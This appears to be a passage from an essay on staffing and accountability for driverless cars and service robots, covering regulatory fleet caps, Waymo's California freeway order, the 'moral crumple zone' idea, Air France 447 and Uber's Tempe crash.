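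This suggests that a regulator could do better than a fixed cap on the number of cars by letting a company add cars once it has shown, in an exercise, that it can clear its current fleet from the streets within a set time. A fixed cap would be easier to enforce, but it would hold back a company that had solved the problem. If Waymo's crash record is accurate, that would lead to some injuries that more driverless cars would have prevented.

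Regulators can also close an area to robots. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places after a passenger said a car had driven through an active work zone. In November California ordered the company off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Extra staff would have been little help at freeway speed. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the company could not use it to answer the order.

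### Blame without power

Keeping a person in the service can also give the company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest an automated system may protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

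One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them badly prepared.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is a less clear case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair because the driver could have braked, but the driver had no say in Uber's decisions to switch off the emergency braking and remove the second employee.

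A remote supervisor in Wuhan, responsible for three cars, would have been a clearer example. The cars had probably lost their connection, and if so, even an alert supervisor could not have moved them. The hospital porter responsible for 40 robots is in much the same position.

Before filling a supervisor's job, an operator can check whether that person could fairly be held responsible for a failure. The supervisor would need to see the problem in time to act, have a control that works, and have the authority to stop the service without asking a manager. If any of these is missing, the responsibility belongs to the manager who designed the job and set the staffing. The operator should name that manager in advance and keep records of what each supervisor could see and how many robots they were covering.

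A porter who frees stuck robots and carries the antibiotic upstairs passes this test more easily than someone hired to watch 40 screens. An operator that can afford only one more employee should therefore hire the porter.
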